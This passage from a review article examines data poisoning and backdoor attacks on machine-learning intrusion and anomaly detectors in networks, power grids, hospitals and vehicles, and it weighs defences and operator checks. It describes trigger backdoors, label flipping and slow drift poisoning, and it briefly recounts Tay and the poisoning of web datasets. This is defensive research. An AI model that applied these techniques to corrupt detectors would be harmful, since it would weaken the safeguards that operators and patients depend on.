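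Fine-pruning cut the success rate to between 0.01 and 0.03 at four of the five poisoning rates in the table. At 0.005%, about a quarter of the triggered attacks (0.26) still got through. Spelter and colleagues note that this was the lowest rate at which the backdoor worked every time, but they don't explain why that would matter. With only one figure for each rate, the difference could be due to chance.

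### Why pruning failed in 2019

Bachl and colleagues had tried similar repairs on their neural networks without success. They didn't assume that the defender knew the trigger, so they disabled the neurons that ordinary traffic used least, hoping to remove the backdoor, but it wasn't in those neurons. Most neurons responded to both the trigger and normal traffic, and disabling many of them only made the detector worse. Further training on clean data weakened the backdoor a little, but took more computation than training a new model from scratch. Choosing neurons by their response to the trigger probably explains much of the improvement in the 2026 results, but a defender has to find the trigger first.

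Random forests were easier to repair. Each decision tree tests a flow's features until it reaches an end point, or leaf, which holds the verdict. Bachl and colleagues removed the leaves that clean validation data rarely or never reached. On one dataset this practically eliminated the backdoor, and accuracy was still well above 99% with 90% of the leaves removed. The method worked even with a hundredth of the validation data. On the other dataset, about 30% of attacks carrying the trigger still passed, probably because some legitimate flows had the same irregularity and reached the leaves that the backdoor used, so those leaves were kept.

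They also plotted how the detector's average prediction changed as they varied one feature across all the flows. A sudden dip towards "benign", at a value that should have nothing to do with attacks, revealed the backdoor. But a related feature also had a strange influence on the predictions with no attacker involved, because the datasets' creators had produced attacks and normal traffic in different ways. Such plots show faulty patterns of every kind, and an expert has to decide which ones an attacker planted.

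### Cutting the trigger's connections

In *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (March 2026) describe a repair that needs no trusted data or retraining. They planted a trigger in 1% of a dataset of simulated attacks on a small company, and changed the labels of the attacks that carried it to benign. They used a type of neural network whose score for any single flow can be written as a weighted sum of the flow's features, which shows how much each feature contributed to the verdict.

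They took the flows that the detector had called benign and grouped them by these contributions. Flows with the trigger formed their own group, in which one header field largely determined the verdict and always had the same value. The researchers then cut the connections between that field and the network's first layer that this group often used.

| Trigger | Recall on ordinary attacks, before repair | Recall on triggered attacks, before repair | Recall on ordinary attacks, after repair | Recall on triggered attacks, after repair |
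|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature | 91.34% | 5.19% | 90.91% | 90.91% |
| Two features | 90.91% | 0.00% | 90.91% | 90.48% |

The repair barely reduced performance on ordinary traffic. However, the groups were less distinct for the two-feature trigger. About 12% of flows with that trigger ended up in the main group, compared with 0.1% for the single-feature trigger. Høyheim and colleagues think the method may be weaker against triggers that use several features. They tested it only on backdoors they had planted themselves, in one synthetic dataset.

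The method also needs data that contains the trigger. A defender who trained on a poisoned dataset has such data, but the buyer of a finished model usually doesn't, and neither does the server in a federated system. As with the plots from 2019, an analyst must still judge whether the odd group is a backdoor or a quirk of the training data.

### Filtering the data before training

All these repairs depend on the type of model. *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) presents a defence that works on the training data and is meant to suit any classifier. It relies on two weaknesses of clean-label backdoors: the poison is all in the benign class, and an effective trigger has to use features that strongly affect the detector's output.

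The procedure has four steps:

1. Fit a simple decision tree and keep only the few features it finds most useful. For the botnet data, this was 4 out of 1,152.
2. Sort the benign points into clusters of similar ones, using only those features. Poisoned points share the trigger, so they tend to end up together in a few small clusters.
3. Assume that the largest cluster is clean, and train a model on it together with all the malicious points. Check how badly this model fits each of the other clusters, add the best-fitting 5% of clusters to the training data, and repeat until 80% are in.
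4. Discard the remaining 20%, or "patch" them by replacing their most important features with values from the clean data.

The third step requires about 16 rounds of training. That's manageable for gradient boosting and takes much less computation than testing each of several hundred clusters separately.

| Poisoned share | Attack success rate, no defence | After discarding | After patching | F1 after discarding | F1 after patching |
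|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50.70% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 85.93% | 90.61% |
| 0.5% | 85.80% | 6.45% | 10.95% | 94.84% | 93.19% |
| 1% | 88.45% | 0.15% | 9.75% | 95.43% | 93.37% |
| 2% | 85.75% | 0.00% | 9.30% | 87.13% | 92.64% |
| 5% | 79.90% | 0.00% | 10.95% | 96.50% | 95.27% |

These results are for gradient boosting, whose F1 score without poisoning or filtering was about 96%. Discarding stopped nearly every triggered attack, but at two of the rates it lowered F1 by around nine or ten points. At those two rates, the false positive rate was about 0.2%, compared with 0.04% or less at the others, a difference of at least 1,400 false alarms per million benign flows. The discarded clusters include unusual but harmless traffic, and a detector trained without such traffic is more likely to flag it.

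The neural network's performance fell far more. With the filter and 1% poison, its F1 score was 52%, compared with about 93% for an unpoisoned network without the filter, and 14% of the poisoned points still got through. Although the filter works with any model in principle, it can evidently make some models perform much worse.

Severi and colleagues also tried a more selective version, which removes only clusters whose fit changes abnormally once the model trains on them. It kept F1 at about 97% for gradient boosting, but 46% of triggered attacks still passed at 1% poisoning. It did little against the trigger designed to blend in. Attack success fell from 52% to 39% at 1% poisoning, but at 0.1% it was higher with the defence (36%) than without it (30%).

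An attacker who knew about the filter could do even better. Severi and colleagues suggest, for example, that the attacker could mix important features with irrelevant ones so that the poisoned points no longer cluster together. This would probably make the backdoor less reliable, but they didn't test by how much.

The filter's main advantage is that it needs no trusted data. For comparison, the researchers adapted a defence called Selective Amnesia, which trains a neural network on random labels until it forgets everything, including the backdoor, and then retrains it on the original task with clean examples. A clean set equal to 1% of the training data didn't stop the attack. With 5%, the attack's success rate fell from about 0.65 to 0.30, and even 10% didn't eliminate the backdoor. For a training set of a million points, someone would have to verify 50,000 to 100,000 of them to build a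 clean set of 5% to 10%. Experts can't check traffic records at a glance as they can photographs, and checking the labels wouldn't reveal a clean-label backdoor, because all its records are labelled correctly.

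## 2021 to 2026: tests on energy, health and transport systems

An electricity company can end up with false labels in its training data even if nobody tampers with the labels. Its theft detector checks customers' smart meter readings, and learns from past readings what honest use looks like. If a customer hacks their meter to under-report their use and the company doesn't notice, its records show that customer as honest. The thief needs no access to the company's computers and may not even know it has a detector.

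Takiddin, Ismail and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Electricity Theft Detection against Data Poisoning Attacks in Smart Grids*, measured how poisoning affects theft detectors, using half-hourly readings from 3,000 Irish homes over 18 months. They simulated six kinds of theft, such as reporting a fixed fraction of real consumption, or reversing the order of the day's readings so that the heaviest use appears to occur when electricity is cheap. They trained detectors on data in which 10%, 20% or 30% of customers had thefts labelled as honest use.

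| Detector | Thefts missed, no poisoning | Thefts missed, 30% poisoned | False positive rate, no poisoning | False positive rate, 30% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 17.8% | 33.2% | 17.6% | 33.3% |
| Support vector machine | 10.8% | 26.3% | 10.2% | 25.7% |
| Autoencoder | 5.9% | 19.2% | 5.2% | 18.4% |
| Average of three neural networks | 5.4% | 18.7% | 4.8% | 17.8% |
| Neural networks in series | 4.8% | 7.8% | 2.9% | 5.8% |

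The autoencoder, the best single model, missed more than three times as many thefts after poisoning. Averaging it with two other networks barely helped, probably because all three had learned from the same false labels. The design in the last row, which feeds the autoencoder's output into further layers, did much better. The researchers didn't test this design against an attacker who knew about it.

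The rise in false alarms is odd, because the theory of one-way label flipping predicts that labelling thefts as honest will make a classifier flag fewer customers. For the autoencoder, the cause may be the threshold, which the researchers chose from the middle of the ROC curve, so a worse curve would raise both error rates. That doesn't explain the rise for the random forest or the support vector machine. The results are good evidence that poisoned detectors separate thieves from honest customers less well, but weaker evidence of how many extra thefts a real company would miss.

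The poisoning rates are also high. Takiddin and colleagues reasoned that up to 20% of labels might be false because unpoisoned detectors miss 6% to 20% of thefts, and they added 30% as an extreme case. But missing 20% of thieves makes 20% of all labels false only if every customer steals. If 2% of customers steal and the company misses 20% of them, about 0.4% of customers have a false label. A 30% rate would mean that nearly a third of customers were stealing undetected.

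Some companies might prefer a separate detector for each customer. With 30% of each customer's records poisoned, the autoencoder's miss rate in this setup rose from 8.0% to 23.3%, slightly worse than for a shared detector. The real danger may be greater, because someone who has been stealing since they got the meter would give their own detector only false examples. The experiment didn't test that case.

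### Meters that under-report while the detector learns

A more organised attacker could compromise many meters at once. *Robust Anomaly based Attack Detection in Smart Grids under Data Poisoning Attacks* (Bhattacharjee, Islam and Abedzadeh, 2022) tested this on three years of readings from 200 homes. For each day, its anomaly detector divides the harmonic mean of the homes' consumption by the ordinary mean, which gives one number for the whole neighbourhood.

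The harmonic mean is very sensitive to low readings. If four homes each use 1 unit, the harmonic and ordinary means are both 1, and so is the ratio of the first to the second. If one home reports 0.25 instead, the ordinary mean falls to 0.81 and the harmonic mean to 0.57, so the ratio drops to 0.70. The detector learns what ratio to expect at each time of year, adds up recent deviations from it, and raises an alarm if the total crosses an upper or lower threshold.

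The attacker can alter existing training examples but not add new ones, because the company registers every meter and expects one reading from each per hour. Attackers who use chaff on a backbone network have the same limit. In the experiments, between 20% and 70% of the meters under-reported by an average of 50 to 300 watts for three months of the two-year training period.

This moved the lower threshold down. It also moved the upper threshold up, even though no meter had over-reported, because the expected ratio for each day is an average across years. Suppose the ratio is normally 0.80 but the attack cuts it to 0.70 in one of two years. The average becomes 0.75, so the clean year is 0.05 above it and the attacked year is 0.05 below, and the detector learns to accept deviations in both directions. An attacker who only under-reports therefore also makes it easier for attacks that inflate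 readings to go undetected.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured the damage in lost revenue rather than the share of attacks missed. By their formula, an undetected attack that lowers the readings of 120 meters by 100 watts each costs the company $34.56 a day at 12 cents per kilowatt-hour. Over 90 days, the loss is about $3,110, or only about $26 per home.

Their defence changes how the detector learns its thresholds, so that extreme days have less influence. The version that uses a formula called the Cauchy loss reduced lost revenue most but caused more false alarms. With no poisoning, its false alarms came 45.5 days apart on average, compared with 364 days for the original method. The researchers assigned the value of 364 days when there was only one false alarm.

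That trade-off is a poor one if poisoning is rare. Abedzadeh and Bhattacharjee tried to improve it two years later in *On the Role of Re-Descending M-estimators in Resilient Anomaly Detection*. In their method, an extreme day's influence stops growing once its deviation passes a set limit. Long attacks produce many such days, so the method also combines the days' losses with a harmonic mean, which large values hardly affect. (The ordinary mean of 1, 1, 1 and 9 is 3, while the harmonic mean is about 1.3.) False alarms were 241 days apart, compared with 117 for the Cauchy version on the same data. Average losses were also the lowest of the methods compared when poisoning lasted two, four or six months.

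Abedzadeh and Bhattacharjee also point out that some meters may already be compromised when training starts. Even without an attacker, faulty meters and network errors can produce readings that are too low, so the thresholds could end up too wide.

### False measurements from the grid itself

Grid operators rely on measurements of the power at each bus, a junction where lines, generators and customers connect. An attacker who falsifies these measurements could mislead operators about the state of the grid. Operators use a conventional check, called bad data detection, to catch faulty measurements, but small, consistent changes can get past it. If nobody notices the altered measurements, they enter the training data for a learned detector as benign.

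Takiddin, Ismail and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Graph Autoencoder-Based Detection of False Data Injection Attacks Against Data Poisoning*, tested this on simulated grids with 14, 39 and 118 buses. The false measurements were either readings changed by up to about 5% or genuine earlier readings sent again. Up to 30% of the data labelled benign was made up of these attacks. For the classifiers, that is up to 15% of all training data, because half of that data was correctly labelled attacks.

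The figures below are for the 118-bus grid, with detectors tested on grid layouts that they hadn't seen in training.

| Detector | Attacks missed, no poisoning | Attacks missed, 30% poisoned | False positive rate, no poisoning | False positive rate, 30% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 30.7% | 47.8% | 33.7% | 50.6% |
| Graph classifier | 3.9% | 12.8% | 2.6% | 11.1% |
| Graph autoencoder | 0.9% | 2.5% | 0.3% | 2.2% |

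The two graph models take into account which buses are connected, so a false value at one bus has to be consistent with the values at neighbouring buses. The graph autoencoder also tracks changes over time, which is probably why it held up best. Longer sequences of readings similarly made poisoning harder at the water-treatment plant.

The weaker models are a doubtful comparison. On the 14-bus grid, the poisoned support vector machine flagged 62.6% of benign measurements but only 39.7% of attacks, so reversing its outputs would have made it a better detector. A detector that has only learned to accept some attacks shouldn't produce this pattern, and the paper doesn't explain it. The graph models' results are more believable because those models worked well to begin with.

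None of these experiments covers network traffic in substations, where a detector would watch commands and connections between machines. *Data Poisoning* (2024), an overview of power grid research, found that poisoning studies on smart grids mostly concern sensor and measurement data. It also found that papers on poisoning propose new defences less often than papers on evasion do.

### What protects the grid if the detector fails

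Missed thefts cost money, and both Takiddin papers warn that theft or false measurements can also overload the grid, a worse outcome that neither paper tested. The 2023 simulation calculated power flows to produce realistic data but didn't include operators who respond to false readings.

Poisoning also causes false alarms. Suppose 1,000 of a company's 100,000 customers are stealing on a given day. Based on the autoencoder's figures, 30% poisoning would hide another 133 thefts and put about 13,000 additional honest customers under suspicion. The company would probably notice the false alarms before the missed thefts.

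Some safeguards don't depend on the detector. Hacking a meter changes the consumption it reports but not the actual current, so fuses and circuit breakers still respond to an overload. An electricity company can also compare the electricity entering a neighbourhood with the total its customers' meters report, which can show that electricity is being stolen there but not who is stealing it. If a transformer delivers 100 units, the wires lose 5 and the meters report 80, then 15 are missing, even if the thieves have poisoned the detector.

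On the larger grid, protective relays disconnect a line when their own sensors measure a dangerous current. They can prevent damage to equipment even if the control room has false data, provided the attacker hasn't tampered with the relays too. But disconnecting a line can cut off customers or push its load onto other lines. A safety system that works as designed can therefore still cause the disruption an attacker wants. In the simulated chemical plant, the attacker's only aim was to trigger the safety shutdown.

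### Rare patients and poisoned records

A hospital's detector checks traffic from devices such as patient monitors and infusion pumps. Some designs also use patients' vital signs, which the public dataset WUSTL-EHMS-2020 includes alongside network traffic. The CICIoMT2024 dataset contains attacks on medical devices over several kinds of connection. An attacker could reach the training data through a compromised device on a ward or, if several hospitals train a model together, through another hospital.

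*A Blockchain-Based Federated Learning Method for Smart Healthcare* (Chang, Fang and Sun, 2021) applies joint training of this kind to a model of patients' health rather than an intrusion detector. Medical devices train on their own patients' data, add random noise to their updates for privacy, and send them to nearby servers. A committee of these servers then uses Multi-Krum to reject the updates that differ most from the rest. The researchers report that the method resisted poisoning well on a real diabetes dataset. The experiment didn't measure how many network attacks a poisoned detector would miss, so the danger to hospital networks has to be inferred from how the detectors and devices work.

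A filter like this can mistake honest updates for poisoned ones, as with unusual homes. A resting heart rate of 140 is normal for a newborn but alarming in an adult, so an honest update from a maternity ward may look more suspicious than a carefully poisoned one from a general ward. Multi-Krum also drops a fixed number of updates, even when all of them are honest. The privacy noise probably makes this worse, since it increases the differences between honest updates and makes poisoned ones harder to detect.

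Within a single hospital, poisoned records can also be hard to tell apart from those of a small group of unusual patients. Suppose 20 of the hospital's 10,000 training records come from patients on an unusual treatment, and an attacker adds 20 records of malicious traffic that the detector will treat as normal. Both groups are small and differ from the rest of the data. Deleting both may cause false alarms about the unusual patients, while keeping both may teach the detector to ignore the attack. More data would help, but the hospital can't quickly find more patients on the same treatment.

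Defenders could instead test each update on trusted data, as some federated detectors do. Chang and colleagues consider a public test set unrealistic in healthcare because patients' data is private. A test set of only network traffic might be easier to share, although traffic can reveal which devices a patient uses and when.

### When blocking a device is the danger

A detector that automatically disconnects suspicious devices could, if it is wrong, stop a hospital monitor from sending an alarm to the nurses' station or prevent a pump from receiving a new dose. The same mistake in an ordinary office would cause only some inconvenience.

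Even a low false positive rate is risky here. A detector that judges 200 devices once a minute makes 288,000 decisions a day. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it would wrongly disconnect a device 288 times a day. An attacker could therefore harm patients without breaking into a pump, by poisoning the training data to cause false alarms, as in the experiments that relabelled normal industrial traffic as attacks.

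A missed attack could be just as serious if it changes a dose or replaces a patient's readings with normal ones. The devices themselves offer some protection. A bedside monitor can usually sound an alarm without a network, and its screen still shows the true readings if someone falsifies them on the way to the nurses' station. Many pumps have built-in dose limits, though an attacker who can reprogram the pump might change those too. Staff can also examine the patient. These checks work better if the detector alerts a person before it cuts off anything needed for treatment.

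### Labels from connected vehicles

Fleet operators can collect sensor data from their vehicles and look for signs of tampering. In *LFD-IDS*, Pooranian, Taheri and Martinelli (2025) studied a detector that receives tyre temperature, tyre pressure and location from each vehicle over a mobile network. A neural network in the cloud learns to separate normal readings from attacks, and the vehicles then receive the trained model.

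The normal readings came from real vehicles, and the attacks were simulated by adding outliers, such as tyre pressures far beyond the usual range. The researchers randomly flipped 30%, 40% or 50% of the training labels, from normal to attack and vice versa. They report that the false negative rate rose from 2.60% with no labels flipped to 54.42% with half of them flipped.

The miss rate of about 50% reveals little about the detector. When half of all labels are wrong at random, they contain no information, so any model trained on them can only guess and would miss about half of the malicious traffic.

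The results at lower rates seem to have the same scoring problem as several of the earlier label-flipping experiments. The table compares the reported accuracy with the accuracy a perfect detector would appear to have if the test labels were false too.

| Labels flipped | Apparent accuracy of a perfect detector | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | 67.3% |
| 40% | 60% | 61.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 51.1% |

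These figures are for the training data. The paper's test accuracies at the lowest and highest rates, 67.26% and 51.09%, match the training figures to two decimal places. Also, random flips in both directions should in theory hardly move the boundary as long as fewer than half the labels are false. The detector may therefore have kept working at rates of 30% and 40% while the false labels lowered its measured accuracy.

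The reported recall and false negative rates also conflict. Recall without an attack was above 99.9%, which implies a false negative rate below 0.1%, but the reported rate was 2.60%. With half the labels flipped, the reported recall of 57.67% implies that the detector missed 42.33% of attacks, not the reported 54.42%.

Pooranian and colleagues also present a second attack, but its published steps are the same as the first's. With 30% of labels flipped, training accuracy was 67.26% under the first attack and 81.66% under the second. If the procedures were identical, that gap suggests the results vary a lot from run to run, although the researchers say they averaged ten random splits of the data.

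The attacker would also need to control an unusually large share of the vehicles. The paper assumes that an attacker can alter data only from vehicles they control, so if every vehicle supplies the same amount of data, flipping 30% of the labels would require controlling at least 30% of the fleet. Breaching the cloud database would be a more plausible way to change that many labels.

### A repair that suits obvious attacks

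The defence in *LFD-IDS* sorts the training data into two clusters by their readings, ignoring the labels. It then assigns each cluster's label to the examples closest to its centre and retrains the detector. Accuracy returned to above 99.8%, even when half the labels had been false.

This probably worked because the simulated attacks were so extreme. If normal tyre pressures lie between 30 and 40 and the false ones are above 100, clustering can separate them without any labels. If an attacker instead reported a normal pressure for a tyre that was going flat, the reading would fall in the normal cluster and the repair would keep its false label. The defender also needs some trusted labels to identify which cluster contains the attacks, since labels that are half wrong can't show this.

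### What a driver would notice

Pooranian and colleagues list possible consequences, including wrong routes, needless braking and collisions after false safety messages. These are inferences, because they tested only the data and the detector. For tyre pressure, a missed attack could hide a real puncture, and a false alarm might distract the driver or make the vehicle slow down needlessly. In most cars the driver can still feel a flat tyre and brake, regardless of the cloud detector's output. A driverless vehicle would need other sensors to detect the flat tyre.

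The results don't carry over to two other kinds of vehicle detector. One watches the internal network that connects the controllers for the engine, brakes and steering, where an attacker might poison the training data through a compromised part or a device plugged into the car. Messages on this network can affect how the car moves within a fraction of a second, so results from a cloud service that reviews tyre readings are a poor guide to the danger.

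The other kind of detector checks messages between vehicles, such as a warning that a car ahead has braked. Some of its training data comes from strangers' cars, so an attacker could contribute false messages without breaking into anyone else's vehicle. If the detector learned to accept them, a car with its own radar or cameras could still check for an obstacle ahead. A car that brakes based on the message alone would have no such protection, which would also put the driver behind it at risk.

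## 2022 to 2026: what operators would see, and whether it has happened

Operators of real networks see only the detector's alarms, so their chance of noticing poisoning depends on how it changes those alarms, and some of the changes look like improvements.

### Four ways a poisoned detector can fail

The tables below return to the gateway that handles a million flows, 1,000 of them attacks. These are invented figures, but each column follows a pattern from the experiments:

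- General loss: an attacker has flipped many attack labels to benign, so the detector flags only the clearest attacks.
- One type missed: the attacker has relabelled only the flows that hijack cameras.
- Trigger in use: the detector has a backdoor, and ten of the scans carry the trigger.
- Wider normal: an anomaly detector has retrained every week for six months on traffic that the attacker was slowly changing.

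| | Before | General loss | One type missed | Trigger in use | Wider normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks detected (TP) | 980 | 600 | 950 | 970 | 850 |
| Attacks missed (FN) | 20 | 400 | 50 | 30 | 150 |
| False alarms (FP) | 999 | 500 | 999 | 999 | 400 |
| Benign flows passed (TN) | 998,001 | 998,500 | 998,001 | 998,001 | 998,600 |
| Total alarms | 1,979 | 1,100 | 1,949 | 1,969 | 1,250 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 49.5% | 54.5% | 48.7% | 49.3% | 68.0% |
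| Accuracy | 99.898% | 99.910% | 99.895% | 99.897% | 99.945% |

The next table splits the same 1,000 attacks by type and gives the detector's recall for each.

| Type of attack | Number | Before | General loss | One type missed | Trigger in use | Wider normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floods | 600 | 99% | 70% | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| Scans | 250 | 97% | 48% | 97% | 93% | 76% |
| Password guessing | 120 | 95% | 40% | 95% | 95% | 50% |
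| Camera hijacks | 30 | 100% | 40% | 0% | 100% | 40% |

With a general loss, the detector misses twenty times as many attacks, yet its accuracy goes up. It misses 380 more attacks but raises 499 fewer false alarms, and accuracy counts both kinds of error equally.

When the detector misses only camera hijacks, total alarms fall by 1.5%, which nobody would notice. An operator who measures recall for each attack type would see the problem at once. If the attacker had instead hidden all attacks from one particular camera, the operator would need to measure recall for each device.

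A backdoored detector produces exactly the figures in the "Before" column until the attacker uses the trigger. Even then, recall for scans falls by only four points.

The range of traffic the detector treats as normal widens over 26 weekly retrainings, each of which removes about 28 alarms on average. If a million flows is one week's traffic, chance would typically move the weekly total by about 44 (the square root of 1,979), so no single week's drop would stand out. The detector still catches nearly all floods, the attacks operators are most likely to notice by other means.

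Slow poisoning can raise false alarms instead of reducing them. This happened in Kloft and Laskov's detector, whose normal region could move but not grow. The rise gave the operator a warning that wouldn't come from a detector whose threshold widens.

### Why fewer alarms can look like an improvement

After the general loss, the staff have 879 fewer alarms to investigate, and a larger share of the remaining alarms are real. At ten minutes per alarm, that saves about 147 hours of work. A better model or a higher threshold could produce the same change.

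The number of confirmed attacks also falls, from 980 to 600. This might make someone suspicious, but the same drop would occur if attackers had lost interest in the network.

Operators can find out directly by inspecting traffic that raised no alarm, but this is slow. The 400 missed attacks are among 998,900 flows that the detector passed, or about one in 2,500. An analyst who picked flows at random would have to check about 7,500 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the detector missed only the camera hijacks and its usual 20 attacks, the analyst would have to check about 60,000.

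Operators who retrain a detector to reduce false alarms can also make it worse at detecting real attacks. Ahsan and Liu retrained their detectors on the harmless messages that had set off false alarms, this time with the correct labels. The detectors then classified those messages correctly, but their performance on several types of real attack dropped sharply. An attacker might therefore cause missed attacks without corrupting any training data, by triggering false alarms until operators retrain the detector.

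### Checks that find each pattern

Replaying recordings of known attacks takes much less work than random inspection because the operator already knows the detector should flag them. If a detector has stopped flagging camera hijacks, a handful of replays will reveal it. If it catches all thirty replays of one type, the operator can infer with 95% confidence that it misses less than about 10% of such attacks. The operator has to keep the replays out of the training data, because an anomaly detector retrained on them would learn to accept those attacks.

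A locked test set works similarly but also contains benign traffic, so it measures false alarms too. The operator collects and labels it once, stores it where nobody who supplies training data can change it, and runs every new version of the detector on it. A test set taken from the same pool as the training data is much less useful because it may contain the same false labels. Even a clean set becomes outdated as the network changes, so a rise in false alarms on it may reflect drift rather than poisoning.

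Neither check will find a backdoor, since old recordings don't contain the trigger. Running an older model alongside the new one can help here. Suppose the old model still performs as in the "Before" column and flags everything that the new one flags. The operator then looks only at flows that the old model flags and the new one passes:

| Pattern | Flows that only the old model flags | Attacks among them |
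|---|---|---|
| General loss | 879 | 380 |
| One type missed | 30 | 30 |
| Trigger in use | 10 | 10 |
| Wider normal | 729 | 130 |

Of these checks, only comparing the current model with an older one makes the backdoor easy to see, and only after the attacker has started to use it. Real results would be noisier, because two models trained on slightly different data disagree about many harmless flows, and an old model raises more false alarms as traffic drifts. The older model also has to date from before the poisoning. Comparing each model with last week's would miss a slow attack, because both would have been trained on nearly the same amount of poisoned data.

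A signature-based detector doesn't learn from traffic, so attackers can't poison it this way. If its rules identify an attack that the learned detector missed, something is wrong with the learned detector. But this check only works for attacks that the rules cover.

Detectors trained on other devices can also help check an event, but the check may be unreliable. Ortiz-Garces, Molina-Granja and colleagues (2026), in *Majority Voting Versus Learned-Threshold Score Aggregation for Verifying IoT Security Events*, trained seven detectors on seven kinds of device from ToN-IoT, including a fridge, a thermostat and a garage door. All seven then voted on 56,000 events. When an alarm needed a simple majority, the error, measured as one minus the correlation between verdicts and truth, was 1.12 times that of the detector trained on the event's own device. When they instead learned the required number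 of votes from labelled events, the error was about 0.62 times that of the same detector. About 500 labelled events were enough to set this threshold. Results differed so much between devices that neither the increase nor the reduction in error is certain to hold elsewhere.

Records of where training data came from don't reveal poisoning by themselves. If a hijacked camera contributed 12% of the data, the records will show that share correctly, but not that the camera was hijacked. Once someone discovers the hijacking, the operator can use the records to remove that camera's data and retrain. Without them, the operator has to either discard all the training data or keep the poisoned data.

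| Check | General loss | One type or device missed | Trigger | Wider normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaying known attacks | Yes | Yes, if the replays include it | No | Yes, with faint attacks |
| Locked test set | Yes | Yes, with recall by type and device | No | Yes, until the set is out of date |
| Older model | Yes | Yes | Once the attacker uses it | Yes, if the model is old enough |
| Signature-based detector | For known attacks | For known attacks | For known attacks, once in use | For known attacks |
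| Records of data sources | Help with repair | Help with repair | Help with repair | Help with repair |

### Documented cases

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, contained 68 case studies in its July 2026 release. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, marks each case as an incident or an exercise, in which researchers demonstrate an attack. Three of the cases involve poisoned training data, and only one of those concerns a security detector.

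That case happened on VirusTotal, a service where people upload suspicious files for many antivirus programs to scan. Someone took a sample from a common ransomware family, used a tool to generate altered versions and uploaded them. MITRE reports that several antivirus vendors then began to classify the altered files as that ransomware, although most of the files wouldn't run. According to AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, the files all had the same compile time, which helped McAfee's researchers work out what had happened.

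The VirusTotal case shows that outsiders can get bad data into the training sets of commercial security products. But the visible effect was to make broken files look malicious, which is the opposite of hiding an attack. The uploader's motive is also unclear.

The other two cases are further from intrusion detection. In 2016, Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to repeat abusive language, and Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours. The third case was an exercise. Researchers found that many large datasets are lists of web addresses, and that anyone could buy the expired ones and replace the original content. For ten popular datasets, enough addresses were for sale to make poisoning possible.

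The ATLAS case whose target most resembles a network intrusion detector is an evasion exercise. Without changing the model, researchers altered the packets malware sent to its operators until the detector classified them as benign with over 80% confidence.

Labels such as "real-world attack" need checking. Trend Micro, a security company, describes one of its submissions to ATLAS as based on a "real-world data poisoning attack" on an AI model in the cloud, but MITRE lists it as an exercise. Trend Micro's researchers had found more than 8,000 badly configured online software repositories, about 70% of which let strangers change the contents. An attacker could have used this serious weakness, but the entry doesn't record anyone doing so.

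The 2023 paper *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* re-examined supposedly real-world cases, most of them from ATLAS. In some, academics had attacked real systems without malice, and it wasn't clear who else would want to attack them. In others, a successful attack wouldn't have achieved what a real attacker wanted.

None of the 68 cases involves a poisoned network or IoT intrusion detector, and there appears to be no confirmed public case elsewhere.

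### Ordinary misses

Detectors miss attacks for many reasons besides poisoning. For example, an attack may not resemble anything in the training data. An older model would have missed that attack too, so comparing the older and current models would show no difference.

Drift can also cause misses, for example when a threshold no longer suits the traffic. In a separate experiment, Ortiz-Garces and colleagues found that a federated detector's shared threshold failed when moved from one kind of data to another. Retraining on recent, correctly labelled traffic should fix this. If the detector still misses the attack after that, poisoning becomes more plausible, although the model may simply be unable to separate the attack from normal traffic.

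Sometimes a detector raises an alarm and people ignore it. A US Senate committee staff report on the 2013 breach of the retailer Target found that the company appeared not to have responded to several automated warnings. In such a case the logs contain the alarm, which rules out poisoning as the cause.

To confirm poisoning, an investigator would need the training data, an earlier version of the model and evidence that someone added the bad data deliberately. A detector that retrains every week may have overwritten the data and the earlier model long before anyone discovers the missed attack.

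This is one reason the lack of public cases is weak evidence. Companies also have little reason to publicise a security failure, and nobody can investigate an attack that goes undiscovered.

The absence of publicly known cases is weak evidence against isolated attacks, but stronger evidence against poisoning already being common. Suppose there is an even chance that someone has poisoned one deployed IoT detector, and that one such case in twenty would become public. The absence of a public report then lowers the probability only from 50% to about 49%. But if there had been 50 independent cases, the chance that none became public would be only about 8%. Poisoning could still be common if far fewer than one case in twenty would become public.

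### Would real attackers bother?

Many security practitioners doubt that attackers use the methods researchers study. Researchers often use gradients, which show how a small change to an input would alter a model's answer. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that real attackers use simple tactics, so practitioners have given little priority to defences against sophisticated ones.

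The group searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved gradients. A security company also gave them data from the phishing website detector it had in use. In July 2022 alone, the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 samples. Most were unlike anything in its training data. Among a small number of the others, the group found tricks attackers had known for decades, such as altered company logos. The logos fooled the part of the detector that compared images, but according to MITRE, other parts still flagged the sites.

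Such layers are common. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection, where an attacker must get past several layers that combine learned models with ordinary rules. An experiment on a single model can therefore overstate the danger to the whole system. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues make the same complaint about studying models in isolation in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*.

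The money and effort an attack takes also matter. In a 2021 contest to fool a phishing detector, the first- and third-placed teams relied only on their knowledge of the subject and needed 320 and 608 attempts, respectively. Of 88 papers on attacks against machine learning at the leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, only three gave a cost in dollars, and none measured the human effort.

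For network detectors, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) adds that outsiders can't see a deployed model's gradients or easily send it test queries, and that traffic features constrain each other. Attackers who target AI systems may also have easier options than attacking the model. In the conference talk *MITRE ATLAS*, Liaghati (2025) gave examples of recent malicious attacks on the systems that host AI.

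These arguments are strong against elaborate evasion but weaker against poisoning, which often needs no gradients. The attack on DÏoT used none, and interpolation beat the gradient method on the water-treatment data. An attacker who breaks into a training server could switch the detector off, but staff would probably notice that sooner than they would notice a working detector missing one kind of malicious traffic.

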